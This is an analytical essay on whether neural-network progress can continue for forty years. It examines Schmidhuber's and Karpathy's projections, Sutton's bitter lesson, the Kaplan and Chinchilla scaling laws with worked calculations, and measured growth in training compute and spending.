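# Will neural-network progress continue for decades? The evidence from scaling, trends and past predictions

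## The claim and its different meanings

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. It takes numbers as input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture or codes for the words of a sentence. It produces numbers as output, such as how likely it is that the picture shows a 7 or that a given word comes next. Layers of simple units, which loosely resemble brain cells, compute the output from the input. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products and passes the result to the next layer. A network with many layers is called "deep", hence the name deep learning.

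In the usual procedure, outlined in IEEE Spectrum's *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns*, a network's weights start out random and training adjusts them. A program runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, works out which way to change each weight to reduce the error, changes them all slightly, and moves on to the next example. The loss is the model's average prediction error on held-out data, which are examples not used in training; a lower loss is better. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP, single additions or multiplications) used to train a model.

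Neural networks are nearly as old as the computer. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a very simple trainable network, dates from 1958. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper that popularized backpropagation, a method for calculating how to adjust every weight in a network of several layers. A deep network won a large image-recognition contest in 2012. The transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, followed in 2017, and large language models, which are transformers that learn to predict text, have led the field since. For much of this history, neural networks were a minor part of AI research. According to a history column in Communications of the ACM, the approaches that dominated AI from the 1960s to the 1980s did not draw on statistics. MIT Technology Review tracked the words in 16,625 abstracts of AI papers up to 2018 and found neural networks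 gaining popularity only from the early 2010s.

### Forty to fifty more years

Some researchers and commentators expect neural-network progress to continue for several more decades, in one version for another forty to fifty years. That figure has no identifiable author and is best read as an informal version of a common view. Similar claims appear in several places. The personal blog post *Four Decades of Intelligent Machines* proposes a forty-year cycle from 2020 to 2060, though the blogger professes to be "as clueless as you are" about what the cycle will bring. Mindstone's *AI as The New Industrial Revolution* has a "next 40-year cycle" in its subtitle and counts learning in neural networks among the changes that begin it. *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (Zador, Richards and colleagues, 2022) makes a more sober and vaguer prediction, that AI will transform society "over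 the coming decades". Its co-authors include Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning.

Well-known scientists have also forecast continued progress without tying it to forty years. In VentureBeat's *10 years on, AI pioneers Hinton, LeCun, Li say deep learning revolution will continue*, Hinton said that the rapid pace would keep accelerating. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever was more guarded in Stanford eCorner's *The Future of Deep Learning* (2023). He expected robust progress, but from improvements in many areas, because large training runs now take more time and infrastructure than they used to. Both forecasts give a direction without a time span, so they are compatible with either five or fifty years of progress.

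### Four things "expand" can mean

*Growth of the field* means that more people, money and use go into neural networks. A lasting fall in all of these, over something like a decade, would refute it, but a stock-market crash would not. Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* compares a possible AI bust with the dot-com collapse, which was only a minor setback for the web. This is the weakest sense of the claim, because people can go on using a technology long after it stops being the leading one. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026), in *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does*, gives the example of steam. Steam power was first used at scale in 1712, to pump water out of coal mines, and it kept transforming the world for about two hundred years. Around 1900 it stopped being the best answer to new problems, as cars came to run on gasoline instead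 and steam never suited aeroplanes. Yet steam turbines still generate electricity from coal, gas and nuclear fission. Someone in 1900 would have been right to predict that the use of steam would grow for another fifty years, but badly wrong to expect steam-powered aircraft.

*Continuity of method* means that trained neural networks stay the main way of building AI, whatever their architecture. This is the sense that the steam story calls into doubt. It would be refuted if the best systems for most tasks came from something else, such as hand-written rules or a kind of learning without networks of weights. A new architecture would not refute it, so much of what is called scepticism about neural networks is compatible with this sense. According to Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, LeCun thinks large language models are a wrong turn but that the first human-level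 systems may still come from deep learning. He and the companies whose products he criticises agree on continuity of method. The psychologist Gary Marcus expects deep learning combined with something else, in which case whether continuity of method held would depend on which part contributed more.

Alexander's own reason for expecting neural networks to stay is that the human brain is one, and it is generally intelligent. That shows that some neural network can be generally intelligent, but not that a network is the most efficient way to achieve this on silicon chips. To estimate how soon a big new idea should arrive, he also uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a thing that has lasted *a* years will probably last about *a* more. His figures fit a simple formula in which the chance that no such idea arrives within the next *t* years is *a*/(*a* + *t*). He dates modern deep learning to 2010,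 sixteen years ago, so the chance of going another forty years without an advance as large is 16/56, or about 29%. If we start instead from the perceptron of 1958 and ask whether neural networks as such will survive, the same formula gives 68/108, or 63%. The two figures are for different outcomes, since the next great advance may well be a neural network too, and they show how much a long-range estimate depends on what one decides to count. Neither uses any information about how the technology works.

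*Growth of inputs* means that computing power, data and spending keep rising exponentially. Several years in which they rose only by constant amounts, or stopped rising, would refute it. The claim means little until it specifies a rate. If the computing power used to train the largest models grew tenfold every five years, it would grow a hundred-million-fold in forty years. Epoch AI's *AI in 2040* discusses a recent rate of about fivefold a year and reasons to expect it to slow. Forty years at that rate would multiply training compute by roughly 10^28, and it is hard to see how anyone could mean that. Even *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which takes very fast AI progress seriously, estimates that the largest training runs can grow only about another 10,000-fold before they reach power and other limits, probably well within a decade. At fivefold a year, that growth would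 take less than six years.

*Growth of capability*, the strongest sense, means that systems keep becoming more capable at about the present rate. The claim fails in this sense if inputs keep rising while results stop improving or improve only very slowly. The World Economic Forum (2022) reproduced a chart of AI performance in five domains, from handwriting recognition to language understanding, with human performance as the zero line. Tests like these have a maximum score, so a curve that flattens near the maximum may only reflect the limit of the test. Flattening is stronger evidence of a slowdown in the systems themselves when it happens far below the maximum.

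Inputs can grow without a matching growth in capability. CFG, a Brussels think tank, accepts in *No, deep learning is probably not hitting a wall* that gains from pre-training (the first stage of a language model's training, on bulk text) may be diminishing, but argues that companies will look for other ways to turn compute into better systems. In Landymore's *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*, Bengio calls a stall unlikely but clearly possible, and says many of those now investing trillions expect advances to continue at the current pace. Because this investment pays for the inputs, they would probably not keep growing for long if capability stalled.

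A forecast of steady progress over decades can also be too slow. In *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Michael Nielsen (2026) explains why he has withdrawn his textbook of the same name. He wrote it between 2011 and 2015, when he expected systems with general human-level ability to be many decades away, and the technology has since moved much faster than he expected.

### Schmidhuber: ten times more computing every five years

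Two researchers have put numbers on the claim that progress will continue for decades. One is Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose laboratories developed the LSTM (long short-term memory, a network for sequences such as speech), writing in Scientific American's *Falling Walls* in 2017. He starts from the claim that computers have become roughly ten times faster per dollar every five years since Konrad Zuse built the first working program-controlled machine between 1935 and 1941. Zuse's computer performed about one operation a second. Over 75 years, fifteen tenfold gains multiply to 10^15, the "million billion" by which Schmidhuber says computing has become cheaper.

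He then extrapolates the trend from the largest LSTMs of 2017, which had about a billion connections. Five more tenfold increases over 25 years would produce rather cheap networks with 10^14 connections, about as many as he estimates the human cortex has. "A few decades later" he expects cheap computers with the raw power of all ten billion human brains together, which he puts at no more than 10^30 useful operations a second. Bremermann's limit, the physical upper bound on how fast a kilogram of matter can compute, is more than 10^20 times higher, and by his reckoning the trend will not approach it before the next century.

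Five years later, in a speech in Riyadh, he was more specific about those decades. He said that small devices would very soon match one human brain and that "50 years later" such a device would match all human brains combined (Malinga, 2022, *Computational evolution leads to smarter AI*). Going from one brain to ten billion is a factor of 10^10, or ten tenfold steps of five years each. His prediction is the closest that a named researcher comes to the forty-to-fifty-year figure, but it concerns the price of hardware.

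Fortune's *Moore's Law turns 50 but will it soon cease to exist* (2015) estimated that the price of computation had fallen by a factor of about ten million in forty years, while Schmidhuber's rule implies a factor of a hundred million. At Fortune's rounded figure, a tenfold gain takes closer to six years than five, and the second milestone would come about 57 years after the first rather than 50, which is a small error for a forecast of this kind.

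The larger gap is between hardware and everything else. Cheap computers with the raw power of a brain fulfil part of what growth of inputs requires, but the price trend doesn't show what they will be able to do. In the same essay, Schmidhuber calls the LSTM insufficient by itself for true AI because it learns from examples labelled by a teacher. He places his hopes in systems that set their own goals and improve themselves. His survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) had already suggested that the more distant future may belong to general learning algorithms that improve themselves in provably optimal ways. The LSTM has since lost its lead in language to the transformer, which appeared in the same year as the essay.

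### Karpathy: 1989, 2022, 2055

In 2022, Andrej Karpathy, a deep-learning researcher formerly at OpenAI and Tesla, rebuilt a network that LeCun and colleagues had described in 1989 for reading handwritten zip code digits. He wanted to see how much he could improve it using advances from the intervening 33 years. The network had 9,760 parameters and was trained on 23 passes through 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. Processing each image took about 64,000 multiply-and-add steps, so by the usual conventions for counting, the whole training run used about 64 billion FLOP. Training took three days on a 1989 workstation and about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop.

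The original images no longer seem to exist, so he made substitutes by shrinking digits from a larger, later collection. He then changed the method one piece at a time, and after that he changed the amount of data. The test set held 2,007 images.

| Version | Test error |
|---|---|
| Original network, as published in 1989 | 5.00% |
| Karpathy's re-run with 1989 methods | 4.09% |
| plus a modern loss function | 4.38% |
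| plus a modern rule for adjusting the weights | 3.59% |
| plus copies of the images shifted by up to one pixel | 2.19% |
| plus dropout and simpler units | 1.59% |
| 1989 methods, about seven times as much data | 2.74% |
| Modern methods, about seven times as much data | 1.25% |

(Each "plus" keeps the changes above it. Dropout switches off random units during training, which makes it harder for the network to memorise its examples.)

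Modern methods alone removed about 60% of the errors but required nearly four times as much training. More data alone removed a third. When the modern methods were already in place, the extra data reduced the errors only from 32 images to 24, and much of that difference could be due to chance. Karpathy then ran out of easy improvements. He judged that further gains would need a larger network, and therefore a bigger computer than was available in 1989.

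He then asked how the networks of 2022 would look to someone in 2055 if the same lessons held. Networks would be "basically the same" in their broad design, but both models and datasets would be around ten million times larger. A person could train a leading 2022 model in about a minute on a personal device, and could halve its errors by changing details of the method. In the most extreme version, hardly anyone would train networks, and people would instead make requests in English to one enormous model.

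This is decent evidence for continuity of method, at least looking backwards. A specialist today would still recognise a design from 1989, and the changes that improved it were to details. It is a single case, however, and Karpathy picked it knowing that its successors had become dominant; most designs of 1989 would look less modern. The projection is much weaker on growth of inputs. He never tested a larger network, though his picture of 2055 depends mostly on size. If models and datasets both grow ten-million-fold, the compute for one training run grows by a factor of something like 10^14. Schmidhuber's trend would make computing about four million times cheaper over 33 years, so a run would still cost about 25 million times as much. A ten-million-dollar training run, which Gwern Branwen's 2022 essay *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* predicted would become ordinary, would then cost 250 trillion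 dollars. So either the cost of training falls far more than cheaper chips alone would allow, or the networks of 2055 will be a good deal smaller than his picture suggests.

### The argument behind the projections

The usual case for decades of continued progress rests on three premises.

1. General methods that can make use of more computation win out over methods that rely on built-in human knowledge.
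2. Computation will keep getting cheaper.
3. Returns to scale will persist: larger networks, with more data and more compute, will go on performing better.

The first two come from *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward). Sutton argues that researchers keep trying to build their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This helps at first and then plateaus, and the breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach of scaling up search and learning. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, deep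 learning displaced hand-made detectors of edges and shapes. Sutton attributes this pattern to the falling cost of computation, which makes "massively more computation" available over a slightly longer time than a typical research project.

The test of the first premise is the historical record of competing methods, and Sutton's four cases are a small sample of it. He chose them in hindsight, and all are successes. A proper test would also count the general methods that received more computation and failed. Wikipedia's article *Bitter lesson* cites a more systematic study of twenty years of papers from a leading computer-vision conference, which found "a strong adherence" to Sutton's principles. That is useful, although what researchers publish is only indirect evidence of what works best.

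Even if the premise is entirely true, it does not favour neural networks in particular. Sutton credits two general methods, search and learning. The chess program of 1997 hardly learned at all, and the statistical models that won in speech were later replaced by deep neural networks. Another general method could replace neural networks in the same way, and that would still confirm the bitter lesson. The premise therefore supports continued growth in AI capability more than it supports continued reliance on neural networks.

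The relevant evidence for the second premise is the long record of computing prices, together with what physics and economics allow in future. Second Thoughts argues from history that the techniques behind Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, reached their limits many times and that the industry kept finding new ones. Past prices can't be used to predict a shock, though. The shock that most worried Branwen in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* was a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which might well hit the chip factories there. The closest precedent he gives is the flooding of hard-drive plants in Thailand, after which, he writes, prices never returned to their earlier trend.

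Scaling experiments test the third premise. Researchers train networks of the same kind at several sizes and plot how the error falls, and later work also fits a formula to the results. One influential early example was a diagram by Adam Coates and Honglak Lee, which showed a range of models doing better the larger they got. Andrew Ng, who presented it in 2010, recalls in *Focus on the future, learn from the past* that it was his main reason for pushing ahead with Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group. Twelve years later, Branwen's essay reported that "the curves have not bent". But experiments cover only the sizes that somebody has trained. A forty-year claim needs the curves to hold across many further powers of ten, so the third premise is the most open to doubt of the three.

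Astral Codex Ten replies that if language models stop improving with scale, companies would try existing alternatives, find one that works, and continue from where the old method left off. Alexander expects this to take only "a few months of confusion". He may be right, and he says new paradigms have allowed scaling to continue before. But if any stall counts as a pause before the next paradigm, no observation can count against the premise. Alexander's estimate of a few months at least sets a time limit, so the premise would have failed if scaling stopped producing improvements and nothing took over for several years. If the replacement were not a neural network, capability would keep growing, but continuity of method would end.

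## Experiments on scaling: what the fitted laws predict

Researchers can partly test by experiment whether larger networks will keep performing better. They vary the number of parameters, the amount of training data or both, fit a curve to the losses, and use it to predict how well a much larger model will perform. If they can afford to, they then train the larger model and compare its performance with the prediction.

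The fitted formula, or scaling law, is usually a power law, in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by a fixed factor. If loss falls as the 0.1 power of compute, every tenfold increase in compute removes about a fifth of the remaining loss. On a chart with logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line whose slope is the exponent. The line is easy to extend, but each further reduction of a fifth takes ten times as much compute as the last.

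### The experiments of 2017 to 2022

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu studied translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They took leading networks in each field and trained them on random portions of a large dataset, starting with about a thousandth of it and roughly doubling the portion each time. For each portion, they searched for the model size that performed best. The project used about fifty years of processor time.

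In all four fields, error fell as a power of the amount of data, with exponents between 0.07 and 0.35. Halving the error takes about seven times as much data with an exponent of 0.35, and about 20,000 times as much with an exponent of 0.07. Most earlier theory had predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, which would require four times or twice as much data, respectively.

Better architectures lowered the curve in these tests without making it steeper. If that is true in general, a new design gives a one-time gain, and returns then diminish at the same rate as before. Hestness and colleagues also expected every curve to have three parts: a flat start where the model has too little data to do better than guessing, a long power-law stretch, and a flat end at the irreducible loss, which no amount of scale removes.

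Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, studied transformers that predict text. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and their datasets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Loss fell smoothly as a power law in model size, data and compute. Doubling the parameters cut loss by about 5%. When compute was used as efficiently as possible, loss was proportional to compute to the power −0.05, so halving the loss would take about a million times as much compute. For a given number of parameters, the network's depth and width hardly affected loss.

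Kaplan and colleagues also worked out where their scaling laws would have to fail. They estimated that the most efficient way to use more compute was mostly to train larger models, with data growing only as the 0.26 power of compute. But limited data puts a floor under a model's loss, and with data growing that slowly, the floor would fall only as about the 0.03 power of compute. The compute law predicts that loss falls faster than that, so it must eventually predict a loss below the floor. They estimated that this would happen at around 10^24 FLOP and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, and described that point as many orders of magnitude away. By 2021 the AI company DeepMind had used nearly that much compute to train a single model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters.

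Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between model size and data did not hold up. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained more than 400 transformers with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In one of their three analyses, they fixed nine compute budgets, from 6×10^18 to 3×10^21 FLOP, and trained models of many sizes at each. For each budget, loss was lowest at an intermediate model size, because a small model lacks capacity and a very large one is trained on too little text before the budget runs out. This best size increased steadily with the budget. For ten times the compute, Kaplan's rule was to make the model 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann's team found that both should grow about equally, by a factor of roughly three.

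Their three analyses put the best model for Gopher's budget at 40 to 70 billion parameters. They therefore trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on about the same compute as Gopher. It answered 67.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, a collection of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%, and did better in 51 of the subjects. This was a success for extrapolation, since Gopher's budget was about 190 times the largest of the nine. But it mainly tested how to divide a budget between model size and training data, and is much weaker evidence about how fast loss falls as budgets grow. The comparison also rested on two large runs, and Chinchilla had a better rule for adjusting its weights as well as a better size.

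Hoffmann and colleagues attributed much of their disagreement with Kaplan to the training schedule. Programs usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights as a run goes on, and Kaplan's team used the same schedule for this whatever the length of the run. Losses measured partway through were therefore worse than a short run with a suitable schedule would have achieved, which biased the comparison towards larger models. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), other researchers have also examined the omission of some parameters from the Kaplan team's counts. Kaplan's trend lines were straight over more than six orders of magnitude, and their shape showed no sign of the problem.

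### The formula and the re-fit

In their third analysis, Hoffmann's team fitted one formula to all the runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which remains even for a perfect model because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text. The constants A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The sum of the two terms, L − E, is the reducible loss. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

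In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) checked those values. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from a chart in the original paper, reading each model's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour. Their best fit had E = 1.82, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. One of Hoffmann's co-authors confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best fit.

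The same fault made the published margins of error far too small. Hoffmann's team reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that links the best model size to compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would require about 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann's team probably did fewer than 500. The 80% range that Besiroglu and colleagues estimated is about fifty times wider.

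The practical advice still holds under the corrected formula, which gives an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter. That is the ratio used for Chinchilla and is consistent with the other two analyses, whereas the published formula implied about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* also found that the advice held up under various changes to the analysis. At compute budgets of 10^26 FLOP and above, however, the re-fit is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

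Developers now often depart from the optimum on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists a LLaMA-3 model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,875 tokens per parameter. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but a smaller model takes less compute each time somebody uses it. The calculations below assume the optimum, so they give the lowest loss the formula allows for a given amount of training compute, which is often lower than the loss developers aim for.

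### What it costs to halve the reducible loss

Training compute, C, is about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the network does one multiplication and one addition per parameter to compute its output, and about four more operations per parameter to work out the adjustments.

1. For a fixed budget, a larger N means a smaller D. The loss is lowest where a small shift of compute from one to the other no longer helps, which happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β.
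2. The two reducible terms therefore stay in a fixed proportion as the budget grows. This is what it means for size and data to be balanced.
3. Combining this with C = 6ND gives a best N that grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and a best D that grows as C^(α/(α+β)).
4. Putting these back into the formula, both terms shrink as C^(−κ), where κ = αβ/(α+β).

With Hoffmann's exponents, κ = 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62, or about 0.154. Compute therefore has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.154), or roughly 90, to halve the reducible loss.

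How long that takes depends on how fast compute grows. The table uses the fivefold yearly growth mentioned earlier and, for contrast, a much slower 1.36-fold, at which compute doubles about every 27 months. (The next section deals with the growth that people have measured.)

| | Hoffmann's exponents | Besiroglu's exponents |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to halve the reducible loss | 91 times | 49 times |
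| Time to halve it at 5x a year | 2.8 years | 2.4 years |
| Time to halve it at 1.36x a year | 14.7 years | 12.6 years |
| Reducible loss after 40 years at 5x | 1/20,000 of the start | 1/97,000 of the start |
| Reducible loss after 40 years at 1.36x | 1/6.6 of the start | 1/9 of the start |

The fast and slow paths look very different in this table, but much less so when we add back the irreducible loss. By the published formula, Chinchilla's loss was about 1.94, of which only 0.25 was reducible. A loss of 1.94 means the model typically gave the actual next token a probability of about 14%. Forty years of growth at the slow rate would lower the loss to 1.73 and raise that probability to just under 18%. Forty years at the fast rate would lower the loss to 1.69, the floor, and raise the probability to 18.5%. The fast path ends with about 4×10^22 times as much compute as the slow one, but a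 probability less than one percentage point higher.

Taken at face value, the formula predicts that the remaining gains in text prediction are small and that most of them come early, rather than steadily over forty years. Someone who expects capability to keep rising for decades has to believe either that removing the last small part of the loss would greatly increase capability, or that progress will come from something the formula leaves out.

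### Stretching the curve to forty years

Chinchilla's training budget was about 100,000 times the smallest of Hoffmann's nine budgets, a range of five powers of ten. Forty years of growth at 1.36-fold a year would add a little over five more, so even the slow path means extending the curve by about as much as the whole range behind it. The fast path would add 28 powers of ten. Data would have to grow as well. If model size and data grow equally, the fast path needs around 10^26 tokens, vastly more text than people have ever written. The formula also describes training in which the model sees almost all of its text only once, so repeating a smaller collection would go beyond what Hoffmann's team tested.

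The value of E is also uncertain. It is 1.69 in the first fit and 1.82 in the second, a difference of about 0.12. This is large compared with the further reduction in loss that was possible at Chinchilla's scale, which was about 0.25 by the first fit and 0.16 by the second. Small models provide little information about E because their losses are mostly well above it, but the forecast depends more on E as models approach that floor.

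The line may also bend, and Hoffmann's own results show signs of this. When the team fitted separate lines to the small, middle and large runs, the slopes differed, and they left the curvature for future work. Schram, Hiller and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws*, conclude more generally that a fitted law relating loss to compute depends on the range of compute and the runs included. A slight bend hardly matters for planning a model a hundred times larger, but it could matter a lot over five powers of ten.

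A power law with a floor may also be the wrong kind of formula. Kaplan's has no floor. From a starting loss of 1.94, Kaplan's compute law gives about 1.05 after forty years on the slow path, whereas Hoffmann's formula gives 1.73 and can't go below 1.69. Kaplan's team knew that their trend had to level off somewhere, so they would not have defended 1.05. But both formulas fit their own experiments well, and they still differ this much outside the tested range.

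Researchers continue to propose new formulas, such as the one in *Skaling* (2026), which combines features of Kaplan's and Hoffmann's. In one comparison, its error on models larger than those used for fitting was about a third of that of Hoffmann's formula, but the two did almost equally well on the most distant predictions. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, reports that the choice of curve, training set-up and fitting procedure can lead to significantly different conclusions. It also reports that many papers omit details needed to repeat the work.

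A good theory could make up for some of this by explaining why the law should hold and how far, but there wasn't one in 2021. Hutter (2021) wrote in *Learning Curve Theory* that theoretical understanding was largely lacking, and built a deliberately simple model of learning that can produce a power law with any exponent. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) criticized studies of deep networks for rarely running statistical tests or trying other formulas, and concluded that the power law was only a good candidate.

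### From loss to useful ability

These laws all predict loss, but people who say that AI will keep improving usually mean that it will do more things well. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested how well loss predicts accuracy on 66 tasks, mostly sets of questions with known answers, using published training records of language models. The usual method assumes that accuracy follows an S-shaped curve as loss falls, starting at chance and levelling off near a maximum. Even when the researchers supplied the true future loss, so that the method only had to convert loss into accuracy, its predictions were off by 3.56 percentage points on average. A small neural network that also used each model's earlier scores and the spread of its loss over individual tokens reduced the average error to 1.99 points.

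An error of three or four points is tolerable, but the errors were larger on unfamiliar models. Both the S-curve method and a more flexible formula that allows for a break in the trend were about four times as inaccurate on model families with other training data, sizes and designs as on repeat runs of models they already covered. The larger systems of the next forty years will be unfamiliar in the same way. Hu and colleagues also point out that averages hide large differences between tasks. As models grow, performance improves steadily on some tasks, levels off on others, and gets worse on a few.

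This uncertainty can favour the optimists too. Kaplan's team suggested that the distance to the floor may matter more than the total loss, so even a small fall could bring a significant improvement in quality. They compared this with economic growth, where the smooth total doesn't show the particular inventions behind it. A model that already predicts ordinary sentences almost as well as possible might lower its average loss only slightly by learning to follow a difficult proof, because difficult proofs make up so little of the text. So the near-flat loss curve of the slow path is compatible with either large or very small gains in ability, and we can't tell from the formula which to expect.

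### Reinforcement learning and computation at use time

Much recent progress has come from methods that L(N, D) leaves out, since they can improve a model without changing N or D. After pre-training, developers can train a model further by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for completing tasks. They can also let the finished model use more computation on each question by writing out intermediate steps before it answers.

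In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training. They single out extra computation when the model is used, which brought especially large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. Leading systems have since reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. They add that more compute for initial training continues to help.

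This weakens any argument that progress must end when the pre-training curve flattens, but it doesn't supply a new curve that runs for forty years. In *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, Lu (2026) cites several studies as signs that similar regularities may hold for the newer methods. Two of them, by Tan and colleagues (2025) and by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), are on reinforcement learning. But Lu notes that researchers have not agreed on a mathematical form for either of the newer kinds of scaling. Pre-training at least has a formula whose weaknesses people have studied for years.

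A developer pays for training once, however many people use the model, but pays for extra computation each time the model answers a question. If each further gain takes ten times as much computation per question, the method will become too expensive for everyday use long before it stops being worthwhile for a valuable proof or a hard piece of software.

Even for the few years between now and 2030, Bengio and colleagues think progress could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically.

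### Does scaling need repeated doublings of efficiency?

Lu's main argument is that efficiency has to keep doubling if scaling is to continue, because each halving of the reducible loss multiplies the computation required. He defines efficiency as the ratio of the computation in a scaling law to the electricity, hardware and time needed to carry it out. It can rise through better chips, lower-precision arithmetic, networks that use only some of their parts for each token, and better software.

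His model assumes that the world puts the same physical resources into training every year and that the computation adds up over time. If efficiency doubles *r* times a year, the reducible loss after *t* years, as a share of what it was at the start, is

(1 + (2^(rt) − 1)/(r ln 2))^(−κ)

If efficiency never doubles, the term in brackets becomes 1 + *t*. With κ = 0.154, from Hoffmann's exponents, the first halving of the reducible loss would then take about 90 years. If efficiency doubles every two years, the first halving takes ten years and the second another thirteen, so the argument holds within the model.

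However, the numbers are sensitive to κ. With the value in Lu's own chart, 0.063, a single halving takes about 60,000 times the compute instead of 90 times. If efficiency doubles every two years, the first halving would then take 29 years of a forty-year forecast, compared with about ten years using Hoffmann's exponents.

The assumption of constant resources is the more serious problem. In the formula, doubling the computation each dollar buys has the same effect as doubling the budget. Developers can therefore keep scaling for a while without efficiency gains if they keep raising their budgets, so calling those gains "required" is too strong for the next few years. Lu accepts that larger clusters and more power can provide part of the increase in computation.

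I think he is right, or nearly right, over forty years. If a training run costs $100 million and its compute grows 1.36-fold a year with no gain in efficiency, the run will cost about $22 trillion after forty years. At fivefold a year, it will pass that figure within eight years. Budgets alone could not plausibly grow fast enough to sustain either rate, so a claim about inputs over forty years depends largely on how much efficiency improves.

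Lu cites two past rates of improvement as grounds for optimism. The computation needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, and the price of using a language model of a given ability fell more than 280-fold over about two years. Lu warns that the two rates are not directly comparable. Neither measures how quickly it becomes cheaper to train a model better than any existing one.

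## Measured growth in computing, spending and ability

The scaling calculations used two growth rates for training compute, fivefold and 1.36-fold a year. Measurements can show which rate is closer to what has happened, and which parts of that growth could continue for forty years. *AI scaling*, an overview by Epoch AI, the research institute that has made most of these measurements, describes a database of more than 3,700 machine-learning models going back to 1950.

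### Training compute, clusters and spending

Training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, doubling roughly every six months, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. For leading language models alone, Epoch AI estimates about fivefold growth a year since 2020, with a 90% interval from fourfold to sixfold. The largest known training run in that estimate, for xAI's Grok 4, took around 5×10^26 FLOP, about 850 times as much as Chinchilla. The fivefold rate is a fair description of the recent past, but its uncertainty matters greatly over long periods, because forty years at sixfold a year would produce about ten million times as much compute as forty years at fourfold.

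Companies train these models on clusters of many thousands of chips, also called AI supercomputers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the computing power of the leading clusters grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019, while their hardware cost grew 1.9-fold and their power demand doubled each year. The most powerful in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had cost an estimated $7 billion and required about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. Epoch AI calculates that Colossus could repeat the two-week training run of GPT-3, a leading language model of 2020, in under two hours. Since Colossus opened in August 2024, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. This is faster than the earlier trend, but the data cover only about two years and a handful of buildings.

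Much of this growth has come from bigger budgets. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the most compute-intensive training runs, counting hardware, energy, cloud rental and staff, had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (95% interval 2.0 to 3.1). At these rates, cost doubles about 1.3 times a year and training compute about 2.1 times, so spending accounts for roughly three-fifths of the doublings in compute.

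The newest spending figures show faster growth. In the third quarter of 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate, Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to just under $10 billion. That is an annual rate of almost $40 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, but the computing power of all the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A company whose spending grows faster than the world's supply of new computing is taking a larger share of it, and that share can't keep growing for decades. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so taking all of it would give them a one-time increase of three- to fivefold.

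### More chips, longer runs, faster chips

The compute for one training run is the product of four numbers:

C = n × s × u × t

Here n is the number of chips, s is the peak speed of each chip in operations per second, u is the fraction of that speed the run achieves, and t is the length of the run in seconds. Increasing any of the four raises C, but some can keep increasing for much longer than others.

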